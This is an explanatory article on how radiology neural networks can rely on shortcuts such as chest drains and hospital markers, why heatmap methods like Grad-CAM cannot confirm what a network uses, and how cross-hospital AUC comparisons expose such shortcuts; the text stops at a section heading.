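# What neural networks look at in radiographs and head CT scans, and what heatmaps can show about it

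## How networks learn to read radiographs, and why a correct answer can rest on the wrong feature

A neural network for radiology takes a medical image, often a chest radiograph or a head CT scan, and returns a number for each abnormality, or finding, that its developers trained it to detect. The output includes no explanation, so papers often print a heatmap beside it, a coloured overlay on the scan that shows how much each region contributed to the number. Even when the heatmap highlights the diseased part of the lung, the network may not have recognised the disease. Since 2018, researchers have found networks that used hospital markers, scanner traces and treatment devices, sometimes while the heatmap highlighted the right organ.

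A chest radiograph is made by sending X-rays through the patient to a detector, which produces a flat image in which the ribs, lungs and heart overlap. Air-filled lung lets most of the X-rays through and appears dark, while bone stops more of them and appears white. In a pneumothorax, air has leaked into the pleural space between the lung and the chest wall, and part or all of the lung collapses. The leaked air typically appears as a sharp black region along the lung edge with no blood vessels in it, according to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025). A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles around the head, and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sectional slices in which structures no longer overlap. Fresh blood is denser than brain and appears brighter, which makes head CT a standard test for haemorrhage.

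### From pixels to a score

A computer stores either image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Most networks in this literature are convolutional, a design that *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains for radiologists. The basic part of a convolutional network is the kernel, a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3. The network lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products, moves the kernel along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembled the kernel's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network sets negative values to zero, often shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and passes the result to the next layer of kernels. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns, and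 their grids become coarser. The last feature maps of a typical chest network may have only 7 × 7 cells.

Many networks then average each of these last feature maps into a single number. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the averages. The score for one finding is

score = σ(b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

where each weight w sets how strongly a feature counts for or against the finding, b is a constant, and the function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The averaging discards position. A high value of f₁ records that some pattern occurs in the image, and it enters the score in the same way whether the pattern lay in the lung or in a corner of the film.

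Training sets the kernels and the weights. The network scores a batch of images, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and the training algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For one finding, the usual loss is −[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)], where y is 1 if the label is positive and 0 if it is negative. This formula uses only the label and the score, with no term for anatomy or the location of the disease, so any pattern that correlates with the label can lower the loss.

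### Where the labels come from

These collections are too large for radiologists to label image by image. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, labelled 108,948 frontal radiographs for eight diseases by mining the written reports in the archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Negation was particularly difficult, because a phrase such as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" mentions three findings that are all absent. The team therefore wrote rules that used the grammar of each sentence as well as its words. On reports that people had annotated, 90% of the pneumothorax labels were right, against 32% for an older tool, though only 22 of those reports had a pneumothorax in them. A radiologist drew boxes around the disease on 983 images, under 1% of the collection. A later release, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images and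 14 findings.

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) did the same for 224,316 radiographs from Stanford Hospital, marking each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. In their sample report, "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" yields two negatives, and a pattern that "can be seen with an atypical infection" yields an uncertain label for pneumonia. The report does not mention oedema, so that label stays blank. A blank means only that the radiologist did not write about the finding, so it is weaker evidence of absence than a negative. One of the 14 labels, "Support Devices", is not a disease, and it is positive in 56% of the training studies. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) adds 377,110 images from a Boston hospital, also with 14 labels from reports.

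Such a label describes the radiology report, which may not match the image. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) is an attempt to correct this mismatch. The single label "pneumothorax" also covers patients in very different situations, which matters more for the question of what networks look at.

### What a test score measures

Developers split their images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that they ideally use once, at the end. An internal test uses images from the same hospitals as the training images, and an external test uses images from other hospitals. External tests are needed because equipment, patients and the mix of diseases vary between hospitals, and a network may do well in one setting and badly in another, according to the review *Chest radiographs and machine learning*. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez,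 Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Stanford images, then tested it internally on other Stanford images and externally on NIH images.

The usual measure of a network's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't show how the network arrived at its ranking.

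### The chest drain

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the trapped air out. The drain is a consequence of the diagnosis rather than a sign of the disease, but it tends to appear in images labeled as pneumothorax. It is also easy to see, while the rim of air can be far subtler. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no background in medical imaging mark the drains in Stanford images. The students managed this after some reading, though images on which they could not agree were discarded. Because training adjusts a network only to lower its loss, the network can reduce its errors by detecting the tube.

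A network that recognizes a pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* why this shortcut is dangerous. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so a network that depends on the drain does worst on the patients who most need the diagnosis. They found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set, and the network they examined ranked the cases without drains less well. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) state that their purpose was to find missed cases, which have not yet been drained.

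A network can have a good overall AUC even if it performs poorly on diseased cases without drains. When both groups are compared with the same healthy cases, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for diseased cases with and without drains, weighted by each group's share of the diseased cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the diseased cases have drains, and that the network's AUC is 0.95 on those and 0.60 on the rest. The overall AUC is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, even though the network does little better than chance on the cases without drains.

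A confounder is a variable linked both to the image's appearance and to how often the disease occurs. For example, a patient with a fresh drain may be too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so a technician brings a portable machine to the bed. Portable films often carry the word PORTABLE and that machine's own laterality marker, the letter or metal token that shows left or right. Disease is also more common among patients who are too ill to get up. The type of machine is then the confounder, and the word printed on its films is a shortcut the network can use.

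Testing a network on images from another hospital reveals shortcuts specific to one hospital, such as its style of marker. It may well miss a reliance on chest drains, because other hospitals also use them to treat pneumothorax. In the post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, John Zech argues that the association between portable films and illness would probably hold in a new hospital too, even though a network using it would not be reading the lungs.

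Researchers are still working on this problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) treats the chest drain as the typical pneumothorax shortcut, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses it as a test case, with training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

### The argument from heatmaps

If scores cannot settle what a network uses, a picture of what it uses would seem to be the remedy. Many papers offer one, most often made with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the network's late feature maps by their influence on the score and lays the sum over the image. The reasoning that goes with the picture usually stays implicit. Spelled out, it runs:

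1. The heatmap shows which parts of the image the network used.
2. The marked region contains the disease.
3. So the network used the sign of the disease.
4. So clinicians can trust the prediction.

The first step is a claim about faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what changes the network's output. The second is about localisation, the agreement between the marked region and the region where an expert sees the finding. Both could be true and the third still false, because a region can contain more than one thing. A chest drain normally lies in the pleural space, where the leaked air is, so we would expect colour along the lung edge whether the network detects the air or the tube. Some cues have no visible form, and Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, object that inspecting maps one image at a time assumes a cue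 that people can see.

The fourth step requires the network to use the sign of disease without relying heavily on anything else, including in cases that were not published as examples. In one of Zech's examples, the heatmap for an enlarged heart covers the heart but also has high values on the word PORTABLE and on the laterality marker.

Papers still use heatmaps to argue that a model relies on the right features. *PulmoSight-XAI*, released in July 2026 by a biomedical engineering group at Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, is a system for 14 chest labels with a mean AUC of 0.932 on frontal and 0.915 on lateral radiographs. The group applied seven heatmap methods to test images with confirmed positive labels and concluded that predictions rest on "anatomically relevant areas instead of dataset-specific confounders". For pneumothorax, the gradient-based maps mark the pleural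 margin.

The maps do not support that conclusion, mainly because of the third step. Agreement among seven methods may be some reason to believe that the network used the lung edge, but it doesn't show whether the feature there was air or a tube. The network could have used tubes. Each network in the system condenses an image into 512 numbers and computes all 14 scores from them, including "Support Devices". DenseNet-201, the network behind the published frontal maps, detects devices with an AUC of about 0.96. The features it uses to do this are therefore also available for computing the pneumothorax score, but whether it uses them for that is unknown.

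The first step also has a gap, because each map comes from a single network, while the system's final answer comes from further models that combine the scores of five networks. The group acknowledges that it did not measure localisation against expert markings and that the system needs testing on data from elsewhere.

Other recent papers vary in how much they conclude from heatmaps. *An Explainable Hybrid AI Framework for Enhanced Tuberculosis and Symptom Detection* (2025) at least compares its maps with boxes drawn around the findings, but then infers from five examples that the network uses real evidence and not artefacts. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) draws much the same inference, more tentatively. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) treats maps that highlight the pleural margins and the top of the lung as a match with "expert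 diagnostic reasoning". *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) presents its maps as grounds for trusting the model, but acknowledges that no radiologist had systematically checked them for spurious correlations. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) is more careful. It includes a patient whose map highlights the enlarged heart and not the implanted pacemaker or defibrillator, but it treats such maps only as a source of hypotheses.

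Testing different steps of the argument requires different kinds of study. Researchers can examine the first step by working out mathematically what a method's heatmaps can reflect about the score, or by altering the image, for instance by erasing the marked region and checking whether the score falls. Altering the image can test the third step if they remove the drain and leave the air. They can also plant a shortcut in the training images, so that they know how it could improve the network's predictions, and check whether the heatmap reveals it. Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings tests only the second step.

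Researchers can also try to decode the hospital or the patient's sex from a network's internal values. If they succeed, a rival explanation to the third step is possible, though the network's disease score may not use that information. Comparisons across hospitals and patient groups address the fourth step directly and need no heatmap. Trials with clinicians also address that step, by measuring whether doctors who see a heatmap follow the network when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

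## How heatmaps are computed and what follows from the formulas

The formula used to compute a heatmap limits what the heatmap can show about a network. Class activation mapping (CAM) has the simplest formula. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for everyday photographs. It applies to networks that average their last feature maps before computing class scores, as many networks for chest radiographs do.

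### From the score to the map

Call the last feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. Each is a grid with H rows and W columns, and Aₖ(u,v) is the value of map k in row u and column v. The average of map k over its HW cells is

fₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

The raw score z for one finding is the total inside σ:

z = b + Σₖ wₖfₖ

Substituting the first formula into the second and swapping the order of the two sums gives

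z − b = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

The inner sum has one value for each cell of the grid. Those values make up the class activation map:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

A cell with a positive value raised the score, and a cell with a negative value lowered it. Because the map only regroups the terms of the score, its cells add up to a fixed total:

Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

Zhou and colleagues wrote the formula with sums instead of averages and set b to zero, so the values in their map add up to the score. A network that scores 14 findings has 14 sets of weights and therefore 14 maps, all computed from the same feature maps.

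CAM needs the averaging layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v) measures how fast the raw score rises as the value in one cell of map k increases. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the grid, uses the average as the weight of the whole map, and sets negative results to zero:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)

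L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v))

In a network that averages its feature maps, adding 1 to any cell of map k adds 1/HW to that map's average and wₖ/HW to the raw score. So αₖ equals wₖ/HW, and L is the positive part of M divided by HW. The division makes no visible difference, because software rescales the map before displaying it. ResNets and DenseNets, two common families of convolutional network, average their last feature maps in this way, so a Grad-CAM picture from those maps is the class activation map without its negative values.

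Because the total is fixed, a score above b guarantees a positive region somewhere on the map, whether or not the patient has the disease. The map is therefore not an independent check on the score, though someone who sees a high score and then a bright region may take it as one. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) also make this point in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a study of three sites. The map does add the position of the evidence, which the network discarded when it averaged.

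### Two networks with the same map

A highlighted position on a heatmap does not identify the feature the network responded to there. In an invented example, a network's last grid has 2 × 2 cells, and the patient has a pneumothorax and a chest drain. One feature map responds to the edge of the collapsed lung and another to the drain. Both structures lie in the upper left cell, so each map has the value 3 there and 0 elsewhere. The average of each map is 3/4 = 0.75.

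Suppose two networks share these feature maps but weight them differently. The first has a weight of 2 on the lung edge and 0 on the drain, and the second has the reverse. Both class activation maps have 2 × 3 = 6 in the upper left cell and 0 in the other three. Both raw scores are 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 above b, which agrees with the fixed total, since 6/4 = 1.5. Neither the heatmap nor the score therefore distinguishes the two networks, which both give this patient a probability of 0.62 if b is −1.

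Then someone erases the drain from the image and leaves the lung edge unchanged. The first network still gives 0.62. The second network's output falls to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.5, so it no longer reports a pneumothorax.

Any two weights that add up to 2 produce the same map:

| Weight on lung edge | Weight on drain | Map value in the cell | Score above b | Score above b after erasing the drain |
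|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

The network in the last row counts the drain as evidence against a pneumothorax, so its score rises when the drain disappears.

Plotting each feature map's contribution separately would distinguish these four networks, but only for someone who knew what each feature map responds to. The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained has 1,024 feature maps. In a real network, one feature map may also respond to either the edge of a collapsed lung or the wall of a tube, because both can appear as thin bright lines.

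### What the display hides

The grid of a real network is finer than 2 × 2, but still coarse. With 7 × 7 cells over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. If the image covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is 5 cm wide, which is enough to hold a rim of air, a length of drain and parts of several ribs. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph and interpolates between the cells. The heatmap's smooth contours come from this interpolation, although they look as though the network had outlined something.

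Zhou and colleagues encountered this limit early, with GoogLeNet, which has a 7 × 7 grid. They removed its last layers to get a 14 × 14 grid. In 49% of a large collection of photographs, none of the original network's five best guesses had both the right object and a good enough box. The altered network reduced this to 43%, although it was slightly worse at naming the objects. Zhou and colleagues attributed the original network's poorer boxes to its coarse grid.

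A cell also draws on pixels outside its own block, because each layer's kernels take in neighbouring cells from the layer below. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) measured how far this reach extends. They built a network with a final grid of 14 × 14 and permanently cut the connections from the lower 9 rows to the score. Those rows correspond to the lowest 64% of the image, but the five remaining rows drew on all but the lowest 24%. About 40% of the image could therefore still change the score, even though it lay beneath cells that the network ignored. Similarly, colour over the top of the lung on a radiograph may reflect a laterality marker beside the shoulder.

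Before colouring a map, most software rescales it so that its highest value becomes 1, which removes any information about how strong the evidence was. Suppose b is −4 in the 2 × 2 example. A map with 40 in one cell gives a raw score of 6 and a probability above 99%. A map with 0.4 in that cell gives a raw score of −3.9 and a probability of about 2%. After rescaling, both maps show the same red spot. For the same reason, a network that checks for 14 findings can produce 14 vivid heatmaps for a healthy patient.

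Finally, Grad-CAM hides evidence against the finding because it sets negative values to zero. This helps with locating objects in photographs, where the error rose from 60% to 75% when Selvaraju and colleagues left negative values in. But the negative values are still part of the score. A 2 × 2 map with 10 in one cell, −4 in another and zeros elsewhere has the same total as a map with a single 6, but the displayed version shows only the 10. Suppose that films from an outpatient clinic carry a particular marker, and the network has learned to lower its pneumothorax score when the marker is present. The marker would affect the prediction for every outpatient, but Grad-CAM would leave it uncoloured.

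### Networks without an averaging layer

Some networks do not average their last feature maps. They connect every cell of every map directly to the score, so the same pattern can have a different weight in each position:

z = b + Σₖ Σᵤᵥ wₖ(u,v)Aₖ(u,v)

Grad-CAM still averages the gradients over the grid, although here they are weights that belong to different places. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed that the resulting map can highlight places that contributed nothing to the network's output (*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*).

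As an example of this error, suppose a network detects hazy patches of lung on a chest CT scan, and one of its feature maps responds to light grey tissue. The map has four cells, with the value 1 in a cell with hazy lung, 3 in a cell with the heart, and 0 in the other two. The weight is 4 in the lung cell and 0 in the other three, so the score is b + 4, and the 4 comes entirely from the hazy lung. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by this average, giving 1 for the lung and 3 for the heart. The heatmap is therefore brightest over the heart, although the heart adds nothing to the score.

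Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

M(u,v) = Σₖ [∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)] Aₖ(u,v)

In the example, this gives 4 for the lung and 0 for the heart. If a network has a single layer of weights between its last feature maps and the score, the cells of this map are the terms that add up to z − b. If the network averages its feature maps, CAM and HiResCAM agree up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM agrees too once the display removes negative values.

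The error does occur in medical images. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), Draelos and Carin trained a network on a collection of 36,316 chest CT scans and applied both methods to the same predictions. In their examples of ground-glass opacity, other opacity and aspiration, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. They suspect the cause is a feature map that responds to light grey tissue, as in the example above, because the heart is a lighter grey than the lung next to it. For three other abnormalities, the two methods gave similar pictures. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

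Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same fault in their network with the blocked rows. After training, its five best guesses included the object in the photograph 87% of the time, yet Grad-CAM still coloured parts of the strip that could not affect the answer. They also studied a simpler network with random starting weights and no access to the lower half of the image. They proved that, with more than 20 feature maps, the expected Grad-CAM value in the blocked half is positive wherever the image is not black, and that its guaranteed minimum grows with the brightness of the patch. The proof covers only untrained networks with one layer of weights after the feature maps. Still, a bias towards brightness would be a problem in radiographs, where bone and metal markers are bright. Several variants of Grad-CAM also use one weight per feature map, including Grad-CAM++, which averages the gradients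 differently, and Score-CAM, which takes the weights from the network's scores.

HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold for networks with two or more layers of weights after the feature maps. It also applies only to the cells of the grid, not to the pixels or features behind them, so HiResCAM gives the two networks in the drain example identical maps.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs with outlined objects. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects slightly better, with a mean overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% in one of the two networks. Crowd workers also found Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object for most kinds of object. Grad-CAM's averaging had spread the colour over more of the object than the network used, so a less faithful map can look more convincing.

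### Grad-CAM on transformers

A vision transformer has no feature maps in the sense of the formulas above. It cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with information from all the others, in proportions set by attention weights. After several layers, a token that began as a patch of lung also carries information from the rest of the image, so its position in the grid doesn't reliably show where that information came from.

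To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, a researcher has to choose a substitute for the feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe six candidates within a single layer, each of which gives a mathematically different heatmap. Many transformers compute the score from one extra token that belongs to no patch. If the researcher uses the patch tokens at the very end of such a network, the heatmap is empty, because those tokens no longer affect the score and their gradients are zero. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, and most did not fully describe how they had adapted it. "Grad-CAM" heatmaps for transformers in different papers may therefore show different quantities.

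Tests of these maps disagree. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used a deletion test, which erases the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how fast the model's score falls. On a small transformer, the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.492 for Grad-CAM and 0.480 for a random ranking. It was 0.221 for attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the result. Grad-CAM did no better on the study's convolutional networks, at 0.495 to 0.525, so the transformer may not be the reason for its poor score. On chest radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues judged Grad-CAM a weak method for their transformer.

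*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) gives contrary evidence. On images of blood cells and breast ultrasound, Grad-CAM gave the most faithful and best localised maps when the researchers combined it with DINO, a transformer whose first stage of training uses no labels. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) tested a network that is part convolutional and part transformer on images of foot ulcers. Grad-CAM localised better, placing 87% of its colour inside the wound against 10% for attention rollout, but rollout was somewhat more faithful on a test that erased and restored pixels. None of this supports a general rule for transformers that analyse chest images. A Grad-CAM map from one needs its own test and a description of how the researchers computed it.

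### Gradients at the level of pixels

Other methods assign a value to each pixel and so avoid the coarse grid. The oldest takes the gradient of the score with respect to the image. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the gradient map is

Gᵢ = |∂z/∂xᵢ|

The gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if their brightness changed very slightly, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. Draelos and Carin explain the difference with a regression, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient gives the coefficients w₁ and w₂, which are the same for every patient, while the contributions to one patient's result are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. The gradient × input method computes such contributions by multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the inputs of each layer, from the last layer back to the first. One common version gives the same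 result as multiplying each pixel's brightness by a modified gradient.

Raw gradients tend to look like noise, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Guided backpropagation gets a sharper picture by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for a cat and for a dog in the same photograph were nearly identical. It can also produce convincing pictures from networks with randomised weights. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Its fine detail, such as the outline of a rib, comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on which finding is being explained.

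Gradients also fail where a network has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose that the score is equal to x up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher x. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if x did. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline image x′ and following the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the actual image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

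Here t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual image). With a baseline of 0, the pixel in the example gets the value 1. The values of all pixels add up to z(x) − z(x′), the difference in score between the image and the baseline. As with CAM, this total is fixed before the method divides it among the pixels.

A black image is a common baseline but a bad one for pneumothorax. The leaked air is also nearly black, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero there and the air gets a value near zero, even if the network depends on it. The bright wall of the drain can get a high value. With a white baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be large in magnitude where there is air, so the air could get a value far from zero.

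Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a set of real images and averages the result over them. The values then add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score of the set. This avoids an artificial black image but makes the map depend on which patients are in the set. For example, a network trained on films from two hospitals may use a marker that only one of them prints, always in the same corner and at the same brightness. If the comparison images all come from that hospital, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero on the marker and the map is blank there. If they come from the other hospital, the marker can appear on the map.

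### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. The researcher covers one patch of the image, runs the network again and records the drop in score, then moves the patch and repeats:

Dₚ = z(x) − z(x with patch p covered)

Occlusion directly measures how a network's output changes when a region is covered. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and preferred 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, so the width of a coloured region partly reflects the researcher's choice of patch size. The patch's filling matters as much as its size. A black patch over black air changes almost nothing, and a grey patch may resemble disease. Occlusion also doesn't resolve the drain example, because a patch that covers the whole upper left cell removes both the lung edge and the drain, and both networks' outputs fall by 1.5.

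LIME covers many regions at once. In the version that Chapagai and colleagues used, software divided the radiograph into irregular regions of similar pixels, then made 1,000 copies with random regions set to zero. The network scored each copy. LIME fits a linear formula to the results,

z ≈ β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …

where sⱼ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is covered. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The coefficient βⱼ becomes the colour of region j, and estimates how much the presence of that region adds to the score in images close to this one.

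SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The value of region i among n regions is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i. In words, SHAP uncovers the regions one by one in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when region i appears. With 50 regions there are about 10¹⁵ sets, so in practice software estimates the values. Chapagai and colleagues did this with expected gradients and 50 other radiographs as the comparison set. In SHAP, too, someone has to decide what a missing region looks like.

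These methods can give different results for the same network even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a network reports a pneumothorax if it detects either the lung edge or the drain. Its score is b + 1.5 when one or both are visible, and b when neither is. Covering one structure at a time doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both structures 0. The Shapley value gives each 0.75. LIME gives each a value between 0 and 0.75, depending on how heavily it weights copies close to the original. Someone who saw only the occlusion map might conclude that the network used neither structure.

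Even tests that rank heatmap methods need random maps as a baseline. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) compared several methods on brain tumour scans and chest radiographs of COVID-19 patients. They started from a fully blurred image, restored the pixels that each map ranked highest, and tracked how the model's prediction recovered. On one of their two measures, random maps sometimes scored better than established methods.

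## Performance compared across hospitals and patient groups

A network that relies on a shortcut should do worse on patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers can look for those patients at another hospital or in a particular group at the same hospital. They need only the images, the labels and the network's scores.

The best-known comparison between hospitals is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this difference was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients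 too unstable to travel to the X-ray room, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Part of it came from the labels, because the software used to label the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on patients they had held back. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

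| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the paper's five comparisons between an internal and an external test, the external AUC was significantly lower. The networks trained at the NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital, and the AUC of the network trained on both fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two networks trained on a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

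The network's 0.815 is the highest of the three Indiana scores, so the fall from 0.931 does not show that training on both hospitals damaged it. The anomalous score is 0.931, which is far above what the network achieved at any single hospital, including the two that supplied its training images.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that did not use the radiograph and gave every patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

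The prevalences explain this number. Let p be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of images without pneumonia that come from the NIH. Now draw one image with pneumonia and one without. The trivial model ranks them correctly if the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which has probability pq. If both come from the same hospital they tie, and a tie counts as half. So

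AUC = pq + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q)/2

The pooled test had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Pneumonia prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2% give about 2,869 and 265 cases of pneumonia, so p = 2,869/3,134 = 0.915. That leaves about 5,519 and 21,797 images without pneumonia, so q = 21,797/27,316 = 0.798. The average of p and q is 0.857. The small remaining difference probably arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the hospital's full collection. The paper's predictive values imply a prevalence of about 36% in those test images, which raises the average to 0.860.

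Sorting the pairs by hospital also explains most of the AUC of 0.931. In about 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the image without it from the NIH. Both images come from Mount Sinai in about 18% of pairs and from the NIH in about 7%. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of only 0.805 on the pairs within Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those within the NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked at least 98% of the pairs in the largest group correctly. By the same arithmetic, the network trained on Mount Sinai alone ranked about 90% of them correctly, although its AUC within each hospital was almost as high.

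Training on both hospitals therefore improved the ranking almost entirely for pairs of patients from different hospitals, a comparison no radiologist has to make. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, and the AUC within that hospital was 0.805.

### Changing only the prevalence

These results could still have other causes, since the hospitals differ in many ways besides prevalence. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, equal for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The last column below applies the formula above, assuming the test images had the same mix as the cohort.

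| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia was equally prevalent at the hospitals the network was trained on, it did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the prevalences moved apart, its AUC at those hospitals rose, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence. This was very likely because the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

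The Indiana column is weaker evidence. The AUC drops from 0.732 to 0.641 in the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai, but with 39 cases the 95% intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The experiment clearly shows that a hospital shortcut inflates the internal score, but it is less certain how much the shortcut harms patients at a third hospital.

### How well a network can recognise the hospital

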